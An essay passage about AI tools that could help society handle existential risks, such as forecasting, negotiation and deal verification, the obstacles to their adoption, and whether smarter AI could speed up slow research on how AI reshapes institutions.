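Some writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, propose speeding up particular AI tools that would help society cope, rather than waiting for AI or doing all of the research by hand. Forecasting and fact-checking systems could help people see a problem coming. Negotiation tools could find agreements that every side prefers to the present situation, perhaps by processing confidential information that the sides wouldn't show each other. Other tools could verify that everyone keeps to a deal. Developers could have these tools ready sooner by collecting training data, designing good interfaces and reserving computing power. Even a few months might matter if a protective tool then arrived before the danger.

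Better tools could make researchers who study slow threats more productive, and better negotiation might shorten the argument over what to do with their findings. AI can also improve public reasoning in some cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, now an old model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

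Forecasting tools, however, are subject to the same delay as the research. A system could build a good record on questions that resolve within months, and that accuracy might carry over to slower questions, but checking whether it does takes years.

Officials may not use the tools even when they work. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that procurement rules and data privacy concerns could keep AI out of government at important moments, and that politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty. Coordination tools could also help a small group take and keep power, which would worsen the loss of influence the tools were meant to prevent.

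Supporters of such tools disagree about which ones need deliberate support. Some argue that companies and politicians already have reasons to pay for better forecasts and easier negotiations, so the market may supply those anyway. On this view, people who care about safety should concentrate on automating safety and governance research, where there is less commercial demand. They would need to train AI on examples of good research, including drafts, meeting notes and failed plans as well as finished papers. Few such examples exist yet for slow threats, so research that people do by hand today would also help train the AI that does it later.

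### Whether better AI would close the gap

The gap between the two kinds of research might also be temporary, if it exists mainly because AI does best on work whose quality can be measured by a simple score. A system that understood a subject deeply enough could judge research without such a score, much as a good historian can judge a history book. Progress in each field would then depend mostly on how much computing power people gave it.

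This is plausible for the parts of research that consist of thinking. Such an AI could propose measures of human influence, find the flaws in each and work out which findings hold under all the measures. It might also reduce the need for new field data by detecting smaller changes or finding comparison groups people had overlooked. If offices come to run most of their decisions through AI systems, those systems could log how each decision was made. Researchers would then have far better records of the change than they have now, provided the owners gave them access to the logs.

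Researchers would still need consent and have to wait for changes to happen. If those delays make up most of what AI can't speed up, more intelligence alone would not close the gap, although better records might.

Even if the gap eventually closes, it could be widest at the worst time. Firms and governments can hand over hiring, lending and benefits decisions once AI is cheaper than their staff and does a passable job. If AI reaches that point several years before it can judge sociology, much of the change will happen while research on it still depends mainly on people.
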